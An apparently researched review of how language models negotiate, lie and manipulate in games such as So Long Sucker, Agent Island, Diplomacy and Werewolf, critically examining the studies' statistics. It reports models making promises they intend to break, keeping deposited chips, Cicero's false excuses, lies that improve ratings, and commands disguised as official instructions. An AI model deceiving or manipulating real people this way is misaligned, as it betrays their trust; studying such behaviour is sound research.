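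The January report attributes the reversal to manipulation having more time to work in a long game. Chips are also harder to keep track of in a long game, and the developer conceded in the comments on the forum post that Kimi K2 had trouble doing so. Gemini may have won the long games largely because it made fewer mistakes about the board.

### The alliance bank

Gemini's most unusual tactic was inventing an "alliance bank". It offered to hold another player's chips for safekeeping and promised to donate them back once the board was clear, but later declared the bank closed and kept them.

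Under the original rules, a deposit in such a bank is a gift that nobody can reclaim. It is also dangerous, because a player who runs out of chips needs a donation to survive, so the banker in effect decides whether the depositor stays in the game.

Gemini's private notes contain evidence that it made promises it did not intend to keep, although the January report says that it never technically lied and misled others only through omission and framing. A promise to return chips is a lie if the speaker already intends to keep them. In one note, Gemini planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly proposing to work with Yellow. The developer counted 107 contradictions between private notes and public messages.

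The report also counts 237 "gaslighting phrases", the total for four stock phrases: "look at the board" (89 times), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). This is a crude measure, because gaslighting means making people doubt what they have correctly perceived, and some of these phrases may have been fair corrections. In the report's main example, Gemini tells Yellow that the captures Yellow keeps mentioning never happened, which would be a fair correction if Yellow had lost track of the game.

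GPT-OSS never used the think tool, but this does not show whether it had a plan, because the tool was optional and the model can reason before it answers without calling one. The lack of tool calls is not enough to conclude, as the report does, that GPT-OSS was "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth.

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the bank disappeared. The copies talked instead about a fair rotation of turns, using the word "rotation" 377 times in 16 games. Every game still had only one winner, and each copy won about a quarter of the games. The developer infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. The even win rates don't support this, since four identical players should win equally often however they behave. The change in what the copies said is more interesting, but it could also have arisen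 because copies of one model tend to make and accept the same proposals.

### People against the models

From 19 January to 19 February 2026, the developer let the public play online against three models at a time. The later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 605 completed games and counts each as a different person, though some people may have played more than once. People won 535 games (88.4%), compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally skilled.

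The report exaggerates the contrast between Gemini's 70% win rate against other models and its 3.7% against people. It concludes from this contrast that deception which works on AI fails on humans. The 70% comes from the ten games at the length where Gemini did best. Over all 73 games in the table above, it won 26%, about what chance would give. Against people, the three models in each game shared the 11.6% of wins that people didn't take, an average of 3.9% each. Gemini did about as well as the average model in these games, so it had lost its lead over the other models as well as losing to people.

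People may have won without seeing through the models' lies. In *Which AI Lies Best*, a discussion thread about the experiment, one player reported winning without negotiating with the models. Another said that the models announced captures and then started new piles instead. Opponents who play this badly lose whether or not anyone believes them. The 607 online games hardly tested the alliance bank, since the phrase came up only seven times.

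The models also fought each other. When a model captured a pile, its target was another model 86% of the time. This is a moderate preference, since with all four players still in the game, a model choosing at random would target another model 67% of the time. It still left the human player facing weakened opponents.

The follow-up also claims that the best strategy is to attract no attention, but most of the difference in how often people attacked each model reflects how often that model was in the game. Qwen3 had the highest win rate of the four original models against people, 9.4%, and people aimed only 3.9% of their captures at it, compared with 51.1% at Kimi K2. But Kimi K2 filled about 55% of the models' seats in the published line-ups, often with three copies in one game, while Qwen3 filled about 6%.

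The 88.4% estimate is uncertain, partly because about 2,900 online sessions ended after at least one turn but before the game was over. The developer argues that losing was not why people quit, since they had been eliminated in only 0.7% of these sessions. But no player had been eliminated in 98% of them, and a player can fall far behind before anyone is eliminated.

The software also had faults. Players in the thread described a donation step that froze the game, a capture that did not register and a model that could not move when it held only prisoners. The developer, who posts as lout332, fixed the donation step and said the underlying data were sound, but admitted using language models to help write the web page. It is unclear whether the games between models had the same faults. If so, the faults could have changed who survived, because prisoners and donations are central to the game.

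### What a win reveals about deception

A model that beats other models may lie well, play the board well or just be less confused than its opponents. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, separated these possibilities in Among Us, a game with secret impostors. Players reported whom they suspected during the games, so Mirakhor could measure how far an impostor had misled them. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with the ability to detect impostors (0.81) but only weakly with the ability to deceive (0.22). An impostor can win for other reasons, such as surviving long enough.

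Defeats call for the same caution, because a model might fool a human opponent completely and still lose by overlooking a capture. To find out whether people fell for a promise, researchers would have to ask them during the game or record whether they acted on it.

The developer plans a better test, in which every model plays the same three opponents with and without talk. The difference between a model's results in the two conditions would measure how much its messages help. This would control for skill on the board, though it would not separate the effect of lies from that of honest bargaining.

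### When the losers choose the winner

Other elimination games replace the chips with votes, which makes talk more important. In the *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur), eight models speak in public, talk privately in pairs and vote one player out each round until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner. The benchmark records how often a model votes against someone it has talked with in private. These votes are better evidence of betrayal than stock phrases because they do real harm, although talking with someone is not the same as promising to protect them. The published results cover models from early 2025, with GPT-4.5 narrowly in first place.

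In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran a similar game 999 times with 49 models, including much newer ones. Seven players with anonymous names hold private conversations, make public pitches and vote each other out until two remain. The five eliminated players then form a jury that chooses the winner. This changes the value of betrayal, because an eliminated ally can do nothing more in So Long Sucker but has one of the five deciding votes here.

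One published game shows how unstable a three-player majority vote is. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW were the last three players left after helping to vote out their rivals, and any two of them could now remove the third. XTFR had made a pact with ZJLW in round 1 and renewed it as late as round 3, but it joined PXBB in voting ZJLW out. XTFR then told the jury this proved that it put principles above loyalty. PXBB campaigned on its openness, citing a time when it had voted against another player and told that player so directly. The jury chose PXBB. Both finalists admitted to turning on other players, so betrayal did not depend on secrecy, at least in this game.

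Murphy estimates a skill λ for each model, such that model i's chance of winning is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

GPT-5.5 has the highest skill, 5.64, and won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. If all players were equally skilled, each would win 14%. GPT-5.2 is second with 3.10. Gemini 3 Flash, which dominated the long games of So Long Sucker, came about 34th. The two games require different skills, but this result strengthens the suspicion that Gemini's opponents in January were weak.

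The ratings assume that a model's skill does not depend on who else is playing, but Murphy found evidence against this. When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the one from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic's. Because the names were anonymous, the jurors may simply have liked arguments that resembled their own. This bias is too small to explain GPT-5.5's whole lead, but a model could rise in the ranking when more models from the same company join the pool.

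## Alliances and persuasion in Diplomacy

Every alliance in So Long Sucker has to end, because only one player can win. In Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, one player can win outright, but the survivors can also agree on a draw, so allies do not always have to turn on each other. Players negotiate before every turn and then give orders that show whether they kept their word.

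### Why players need allies

Seven players each control one power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 contain a *supply centre*. Each power starts with three or four centres and can maintain one army or fleet per centre. A player who holds 18 centres wins.

Each year has a spring and an autumn turn. In each turn, players first talk, mostly in private pairs, and may promise anything. They then write secret orders for all their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. After the autumn turn, powers that gained centres may build units, and those that lost centres must disband some.

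All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another by itself. An attacker needs *support* from a second unit, which stays where it is and adds its strength to the attack. A unit can support another power's units as well as its own. Powers form alliances mainly for this reason, because a power with three or four units can rarely overcome a neighbour alone.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the strait to the south. England promises to support the German fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees to move there. Suppose also that a Russian fleet holds Sweden, and that Russia has secretly offered to support a German attack on Norway instead. The table shows the outcome of each combination of orders.

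| | Germany attacks Sweden | Germany attacks Norway with Russian support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **England supports the attack on Sweden** | Two units against one: Germany takes Sweden | Two units against one: Germany takes Norway |
| **England withholds support and stays in Norway** | One unit against one: the attack fails | Two units against one: Germany takes Norway |

If both keep their promises, Russia loses Sweden. If England withholds its support, Germany wastes a turn and has reason to distrust England. If Germany breaks its promise, England loses Norway. England could have prevented this by using a second unit to support Norway's defence, but that unit would then have been unavailable elsewhere. An ally is therefore valuable even when it does nothing, because a player who trusts a neighbour can leave that border lightly defended, at the risk of losing a province if the neighbour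 attacks.

### How Cicero combined talk and planning

In 2022 a team at Meta built Cicero, the first program to play Diplomacy with full negotiation at the level of strong human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a language model with a separate planner. The team trained the 2.7-billion-parameter language model on messages from about 40,000 human games.

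1. **Prediction.** The planner estimated what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. **Planning.** It chose Cicero's best orders against those predictions. For each conversation partner, it also looked for orders that the partner might plausibly give and that would help Cicero most. The team called the two sets of orders together an *intent*.
3. **Writing.** The language model turned the intent into a message. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the partner's help, for example, the message might ask for that support.
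4. **Filtering.** Other programs removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would make Cicero's planned orders less successful.
5. **Replanning.** Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, and played the last one.

The prediction step had to allow for players who lie. The planner assumed that player i chooses a policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities for its possible orders, that maximises

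uᵢ(πᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the policy's expected value, given what the others are likely to do. τᵢ is how a human would probably play after the same conversation, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ is from τᵢ. The larger λ is, the more the prediction follows typical human play over self-interest. In the solution, each order's probability is proportional to τᵢ e^(uᵢ/λ).

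Suppose humans in an ally's position keep a certain promise 80% of the time. If breaking it would be worth λ more to this ally than keeping it, the odds of betrayal rise from 1:4 to e:4, a probability of about 40%. If breaking it would be worth 3λ more, the probability is 83%. Cicero could thus expect a betrayal without judging whether a message was sincere.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

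### Did it win by talking?

The league results could not show whether Cicero won through its messages or its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were Cicero's usual ones, a version of those limited to statements about moves, or random messages from old human games.

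The content of messages between copies of Cicero had little effect on how many supply centres they had. The better of the two meaningful kinds of message brought 0.2 more centres than random messages did, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more. But copies of one program can already predict one another well, so they may have less to gain from talking than a program that plays with people.

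Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with both people and Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. All players recorded their planned orders before negotiating. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to. By this measure, people's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's to people 10.9%. The people knew a program was playing and became good at identifying it, which may have made them less receptive to its suggestions.

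The results are good evidence that superior tactics were enough to make Cicero a strong player and that it was not unusually persuasive. They do not show that it could have beaten people without talking, because the researchers never had it play against people without sending messages. The other six players might ally against a player who does not answer them.

Moves can also win trust. Meta's Diplodocus, which is not a language model, plays a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, describes a game against Diplodocus. Playing Italy, Diplodocus entered one of Zijlstra's home centres but then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they needed no help. Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left a weak point, which Diplodocus attacked at once.

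### Did it lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this with examples from its games. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression pact with Russia. After a breakdown took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

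Some of the broken promises follow from Cicero's design. Cicero based its messages on the planner's orders only for the current turn. For later turns, it relied on a prediction of what a human would do, so a long-term pact did not bind the planner. Cicero could also change its plan after describing it truthfully. The promise to England was still dishonest, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made that promise.

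The filters led to a less direct form of deception. According to Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way*, when Cicero planned to attack a player, an honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter rejected it and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept working with Cicero. Zijlstra suggests that the model learned the excuse from people who had also been silent for a while.

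Wongkamjan and colleagues found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of their detection program's flags were wrong, and the program looked only for specific moves that the sender had promised and not made, so it could not detect silence or a false excuse. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Bakhtin and colleagues make. Cicero seldom contradicted the orders it had announced, but it misled people in other ways.

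### Letting general models play

Cicero needed a planner and training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets ordinary language models play without any training on the game. The work first appeared in 2025, and the models date from that year or earlier.

The main difficulty was turning a map into text. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the program lists the neighbouring provinces and notes the Austrian fleet in Trieste. It also works out the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units and to supply centres that Italy does not hold, allowing for the fact that armies cannot cross water without a fleet. The published example wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, so some of this information may have misled the models. The prompt also contains the model's goals, recent orders, a private diary, and a rating of every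 other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

Small changes to this text affected how well the models played. The models gave more valid orders when the program repeated the list of possible moves in a short form, and when it left out earlier orders, which they tended to copy. Even so, 6% to 14% of orders in the main test were invalid.

In that test, each model played France in 20 games. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other powers. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

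score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win),

where Y_alive is the year in which the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and SC is its number of supply centres at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise, Y_max is the final year and Y_win the year of the win. The published scores fit this formula if years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with 16 centres scores 25 + 16 = 41, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

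OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 came second with 40.6. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4, little more than the 25 points for surviving. Larger models generally did better, but the top six scores are too close to rank those models reliably.

### Did good relations hold o3 back?

Other powers usually rate a player less favourably as its military grows. They rated o3 well for its size even when it had a large army, and rated Kimi K2 much lower. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations had a drawback, because o3 might hesitate to take territory from its friends, so they repeated the test without messages. In these games, o3 led Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when the models could talk.

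This fits the idea that promises restrained o3, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that talking helped Kimi K2 rather than holding o3 back. In one game, Kimi K2 used threats, which require messages, to make Italy move its units. The two leads do not show which model's score changed.

The difference may also be due to chance. The lead of 3.1 points is statistically significant and the lead of 0.65 is not, but this does not show that the two leads differ. Judging by the published margins of error and p-values, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time even if talking had no effect on the lead.

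A better test would count from o3's orders how often it passed up an easy capture from a friendly power compared with a hostile one. The researchers have no direct evidence that o3 gave up territory to keep its word, because their analysis of promises did not include it.

### Turkey tries to win back its neighbours

To study persuasion separately, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its relations. The researchers told it which approach to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy or an appeal to fairness. They ran each approach 20 times with each of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini playing Turkey. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played all six other powers.

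An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if it moved only one step up the scale, to "unfriendly". Lies and apologies worked best, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time overall. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness succeeded so rarely that they may have had no effect. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini achieved no significant change with any of these five approaches. In another condition, messages that disguised a command as an official instruction shifted the ratings much further than ordinary persuasion did.

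The experiment has no condition in which Turkey stays silent, but the three weak approaches partly serve as a control. If ratings had tended to improve on their own, they would have improved under those approaches too. Something about the lies and apologies therefore seems to have mattered. Lies may have worked because they can give the listener a new reason to act, such as a claim that a neighbour is about to attack, while an appeal to fairness does not change the listener's interests.

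The result covers only how the other powers rated Turkey. Mistral-Small could raise its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and still attack Turkey on the same turn. Comparing the other powers' orders as well would show whether Turkey was any safer. All the listeners were also copies of one small model, so the ranking of approaches may reflect that model's tendencies. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently.

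### How wording changes aggression

Models often ordered their units to *hold*, which means to stay where they are. A player who mostly holds will not capture many centres, though holding can be a sensible defence. The researchers wrote three increasingly forceful prompts to discourage holding and measured their effect on Mistral-Small.

| Prompt | Share of orders to hold |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 58.9% |
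| Tells the model to support its own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Describes nearly every hold as a wasted turn | 40.8% |
| Claims that holding never wins and compares units to conquistadors | 24.1% |

With the last prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. The prompt also contained more examples of support orders, so the improvement may come partly from better instruction and not only from the aggressive language.

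A low rate of aggression in such a game is therefore weak evidence that a model is peaceful, because the model may lack the skill to attack or may have failed to infer that it should. A high rate can also mislead if the prompt calls for aggression. Duffy and colleagues describe their main test as using minimal instruction, but the appendix to their 2025 version shows a standard prompt with instructions for every power to seek world domination and "expand aggressively". The models were following an instruction when they attacked their neighbours. Similarly, the agents in Vending-Bench had orders to maximise profit.

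Newer models can still play passively. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.4 stayed at five centres for 13 consecutive phases. The model chose the same plan, to secure its Balkan frontier, in 14 of 15 steps. An agent that learned reusable skills grew to six centres by repeatedly using one fleet to support another. This is one example, and the two agents' units were in different parts of the map.

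Changing the game's goal can alter how players behave more fundamentally than changing the tone. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a variant called *Welfare Diplomacy*, in which each player earns points every winter equal to their supply centres minus their units. A power with five centres earns nothing if it has five units, but 3 points if it has two. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no single winner, so all players can do well by disarming together, but a power that disarms alone is easier to attack.

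### Which promises the models kept

In the main version of the game, Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France kept them in its next orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Defence, such as a pact not to attack | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit or plan | Overall |
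| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | – |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | – |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | 51% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models understand strategic cost, since the models keep the promises that restrict them least. A simpler explanation is that promises of neutrality are easier to carry out. A model can keep one by doing nothing, and many of these models held their units more than half the time, while a promise of support requires a specific, valid order. The prompt listed the possible supports for a model's own units, but the model had to work out how to support another power's units, so some apparent betrayals may have been failures to write the right order.

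The judging method may also have inflated the figures. Its instructions counted phrases such as "let's" and "we should" as implicit agreements, so a proposal the other power rejected could count as a broken promise. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so their agreement shows that the method is fairly consistent but doesn't establish that it is correct. The broken-promise rates also can't be compared with the 1.5% for people in the Cicero games, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

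The difference between Kimi K2 and Gemini is more informative, because the same judging rules applied to both. Kimi K2 made more promises of joint attacks, which all four models often broke, but this explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. Most of the difference comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini did.

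Two games suggest that Kimi K2's conduct depended on its opponent. Playing France against Devstral-Small's Italy, it threatened war unless Italy withdrew two units. Italy complied, but France later invaded anyway. Playing Turkey against o3's Russia, Kimi K2 gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, but Russia then attacked Turkey's other territory. Facing elimination, Kimi K2 agreed to disband its last fleet and passed on information about Italy.

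Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 dominates weak models and submits to strong ones. That may be right, but Kimi K2 also played from different positions, a powerful France in one game and a threatened Turkey in the other. Replaying each position with the opposing models swapped could separate the two explanations.

### Negotiation tactics of people and models

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, classified messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. The researchers compared several models' labels with their own, then used a small Qwen3 model to label the messages from 4,000 human games.

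Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. Players who write more will use more of every tactic, so the analysis also controlled for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, while reassurance, personal thoughts and sharing information were now associated with smaller ones.

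These are correlations, and success can also make players talk more. A player about to capture a centre has moves to discuss and allies to coordinate, and a player may reassure a partner because the partnership is in trouble. Eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers even when both held the same number of centres, most clearly at five and six. This makes it less likely that winners talked more only because they were ahead, but players with the same number of centres may not have equally good prospects.

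To compare people with models, Li and colleagues took 1,000 negotiations from human games and asked three small models to write a reply in each. Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, used the most human-like mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the least human-like. All three models shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance too rarely. Their messages were also more assertive than people's, with less humour and less hedging about what they would do.

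Further training on human messages brought the models' mix of tactics closer to that of humans. Li and colleagues took these messages from periods when the writer was gaining centres, but never had the trained models play a game. There is little reason to assume the models would win more often, because the tactics they lacked most, personal thoughts and reassurance, were among those associated with smaller gains after controlling for message length.

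Training a model on Diplomacy can also change how it negotiates. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) catalogues patterns in the messages and diaries of models that learned the game through trial and error. One pattern is possessive language about territory, as when France declares that it needs Burgundy and Spain. Another is labelled "Machiavellian self-reflection", but the diary entry that illustrates it only records an alliance, a truce and other agreements, and expresses satisfaction at having managed the other powers. A player could write such an entry whether it intended to keep every agreement or break them all, and only its later orders would show which.

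## Hidden roles in Werewolf and Among Us

In Diplomacy, everyone can see which power each player controls, and only the players' plans are secret. In a *social-deduction game*, the sides are secret too. A minority with hidden roles tries to deceive a majority trying to identify it. The best-known example is Werewolf, also called Mafia. At the start, a few players secretly learn that they are werewolves, and the rest are villagers. Each night, the wolves choose a villager to kill. Each day, the survivors debate and vote one player out. The villagers win if they get rid of every wolf, and the wolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

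The wolves know who is on which side, while each villager knows only their own role. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) calls this a game between an "uninformed majority" and an "informed minority". Many versions also give the village a *seer*, who secretly checks one player each night, and a *doctor*, who protects one player from the wolves.

### What random voting would achieve

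To see how much the wolves' knowledge is worth, take eight players, two of them wolves, with no special roles. The game starts with a day. Suppose that each vote removes a player at random and that the wolves then kill a villager. Let V(n, w) be the village's chance of winning at the start of a day with n players, w of them wolves. The vote hits a wolf with probability w/n, and two players leave before the next vote, so

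V(n, w) = (w/n) V(n − 2, w − 1) + (1 − w/n) V(n − 2, w).

V is 1 if no wolves remain and 0 if wolves make up at least half of the players. Working up from small groups gives

- V(4, 1) = 1/4
- V(6, 1) = 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 3/8
- V(6, 2) = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- V(8, 2) = 1/4 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 1/12 = 5/32.

The village wins about 16% of games, although it starts with three quarters of the players. Its chance rises to V(7, 2) = 8/35, or 23%, if the wolves kill someone before the first vote, because the village still has up to three votes and chooses from fewer players each time.

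Treating each vote as a random draw overstates the village's chances, since wolves can vote together. On a day with three villagers and two wolves, a random draw removes a wolf 40% of the time. Suppose each villager votes for a random other player, both wolves vote for the same villager, and ties are broken at random. The vote then removes a wolf 9 times in 64, or about 14% of the time.

*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses this problem in The Traitors, a television game similar to Werewolf. Random voting is the best that players without information can do, but it hides collusion. The proposed remedy is a fixed circle of votes, such as everyone voting for the player on their left. Each player then receives one vote, and anyone who departs from the pattern is easy to spot.

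The village's baseline win rate depends heavily on the rules. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), a Google test with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers, reports that the village won 1.2% of simulated games without strategic communication.

### What an accusation can reveal

Villagers can beat these odds only if they learn something from what others say and do. "I am innocent" tells them nothing. A villager in the eight-player game knows that two of the other seven are wolves, so each has a 2/7 chance of being one. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a statement:

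new odds = old odds × P(statement if wolf) / P(statement if villager).

Wolves and villagers all claim to be innocent, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a player is a wolf. In cheap-talk theory, this kind of uninformative talk is called babbling.

An accusation can carry information because villagers and wolves differ in whom they accuse. Suppose player A accuses player B, and the listener is a villager. Assume a villager is three times as likely to accuse any given wolf as any given villager, while a wolf accuses a random villager and never its partner. The table shows how likely the accusation is in each case.

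| | If B is a wolf | If B is a villager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is a villager and accuses B | 5/6 × 3/11 | 2/3 × 1/11 |
| A is a wolf and accuses B | 0 | 1/3 × 1/6 |
| Total | 0.227 | 0.116 |

Before the accusation, the odds that B is a wolf are 2 to 5. Multiplying them by 0.227/0.116 gives about 0.78, so B's chance of being a wolf rises from 29% to 44%. If villagers accused people blindly, it would fall from 29% to 24%, because wolves accuse only villagers. How much an accusation reveals therefore depends on the accuser's evidence, such as a contradiction or a suspicious vote.

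A seer's report is much stronger evidence. To a villager, any of 21 pairs of players could be the wolves, and a reliable report that one player is a wolf leaves only six pairs. But a wolf can also claim to be the seer. Xu, Meng and colleagues built CSP4SDG, a program that works out hidden roles by treating events and statements as constraints. It puts evidence and players' assertions in separate classes because an assertion may be a lie.

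### From the first agents to Game Arena

*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) reviews the work that began in 2023. In one early system, which played about as well as people, a language model proposed actions and a second program, trained by trial and error, chose among them. Another system learned from 19,000 games. Researchers also tested models on Avalon, in which players vote on who joins each mission and hidden traitors can make missions fail. Unlike Werewolf, Avalon does not eliminate players during the game. *Werewolf Arena* then let agents bid for the right to speak, so that those with the most to say could speak first.

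*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes a model trained first on expert players' speeches, moves and reasoning, and then on games with other agents. It won an average of 60% of its matches against human experts. Judges who tried to tell from its conversation whether it was a machine were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena, their public set of contests between general models, in February 2026. The players debate in ordinary language over several rounds and vote. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that a model has to succeed both as a villager and as a werewolf. The leaderboard combines each model's results into an "Equilibrium Rating".

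Kelly does not give the formula, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* explains the general idea behind ratings of this kind, which is to treat the choice of model as a game in its own right. An equilibrium is a mix of models that no single model can beat on average, and a model's rating depends on how it does against that mix. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If someone enters a second copy of B, A gains an extra easy opponent, which can raise A's score under Elo, the rating system from chess. An equilibrium rating can avoid this by dividing B's share of the mix between the two copies.

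On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. In the latest published ranking, from 2 April, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.4 was first with a score of 0.00078 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was second with −0.0038. The best models would be expected to score close to zero if the rating compares each model with an equilibrium mix. The order of these two models is uncertain because the gap between their scores is tiny and no margin of error is given. Newer models such as GPT-6 Sol could not have been in the April ranking.

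A single rating also can't show whether a model is better at lying or at catching liars.

### Manipulation and resistance in the Foaster games

Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, rated models separately in each role. Each of seven models played ten matches against every other model, five on each side. In each match, one model controlled both wolves and the other controlled all four villagers. The village had a seer and a *witch*, who can save one player and kill one player during the game. Before the first night, the players elected a mayor to break tied votes.

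According to The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. Foaster measured manipulation as the share of days on which the village voted out one of its own when a given model played the wolves.

| Model playing the wolves | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 32% |
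| GPT-OSS 120B | 14% | 0% |

On day 1, a random draw would remove a villager 60% of the time if the wolves' first attack succeeds and leaves five players alive, and 67% of the time if the witch prevents it and six remain. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore did no better than chance, and the models below it did worse, so their opponents were finding wolves. Only GPT-5 made villages do clearly worse than a random draw. Even its 93% is close to the 86% that two wolves would get in the five-player example above by voting together against villagers who guess blindly, so its achievement was to prevent the villagers from using what they knew.

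The drop on day 2 is harder to interpret because it is based only on games that lasted that long, including some in which the village had already caught a wolf. Foaster advises treating the differences as "directional".

Foaster measures resistance by counting how often a village votes out a wolf on day 1 and how often it removes its own seer or witch, an error it calls *auto-sabotage*. In one game, the seer correctly named the mayor as a wolf. Two villagers run by GPT-OSS, one of them the witch, answered that there was no concrete proof and voted out the seer. Auto-sabotage partly reflects luck, because two of the four villagers hold special roles and a random mistake would remove one of them half the time.

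Some wolves gave themselves away. In one game, a Kimi K2 wolf mentioned whom the wolves had attacked the previous night, which only the wolves and the witch could know. It then claimed to be the witch, betting in its private reasoning that the real witch would stay silent to avoid exposure. The lie protected it for a while, but the real witch, who knew the claim was false, later used the deadly potion on it.

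### A player who wants to be voted out

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can vote for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wants. Mittal added a *Jester*, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case both the villagers and the wolves lose. Each game had ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two wolves and the Jester, with no seer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 each played 20 games, with one model playing every role in a game. In half of these games, the Jester could read lessons that the model had written after earlier games.

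The Jester won 55% of all games, the villagers 37% and the wolves 8%. The Jester's win rate ranged from 30% to 70% across the six combinations of model and condition. In 60% to 70% of games, GPT-4.1's wolves voted the Jester out on day one, which immediately lost them the game. The instructions warned every other role that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

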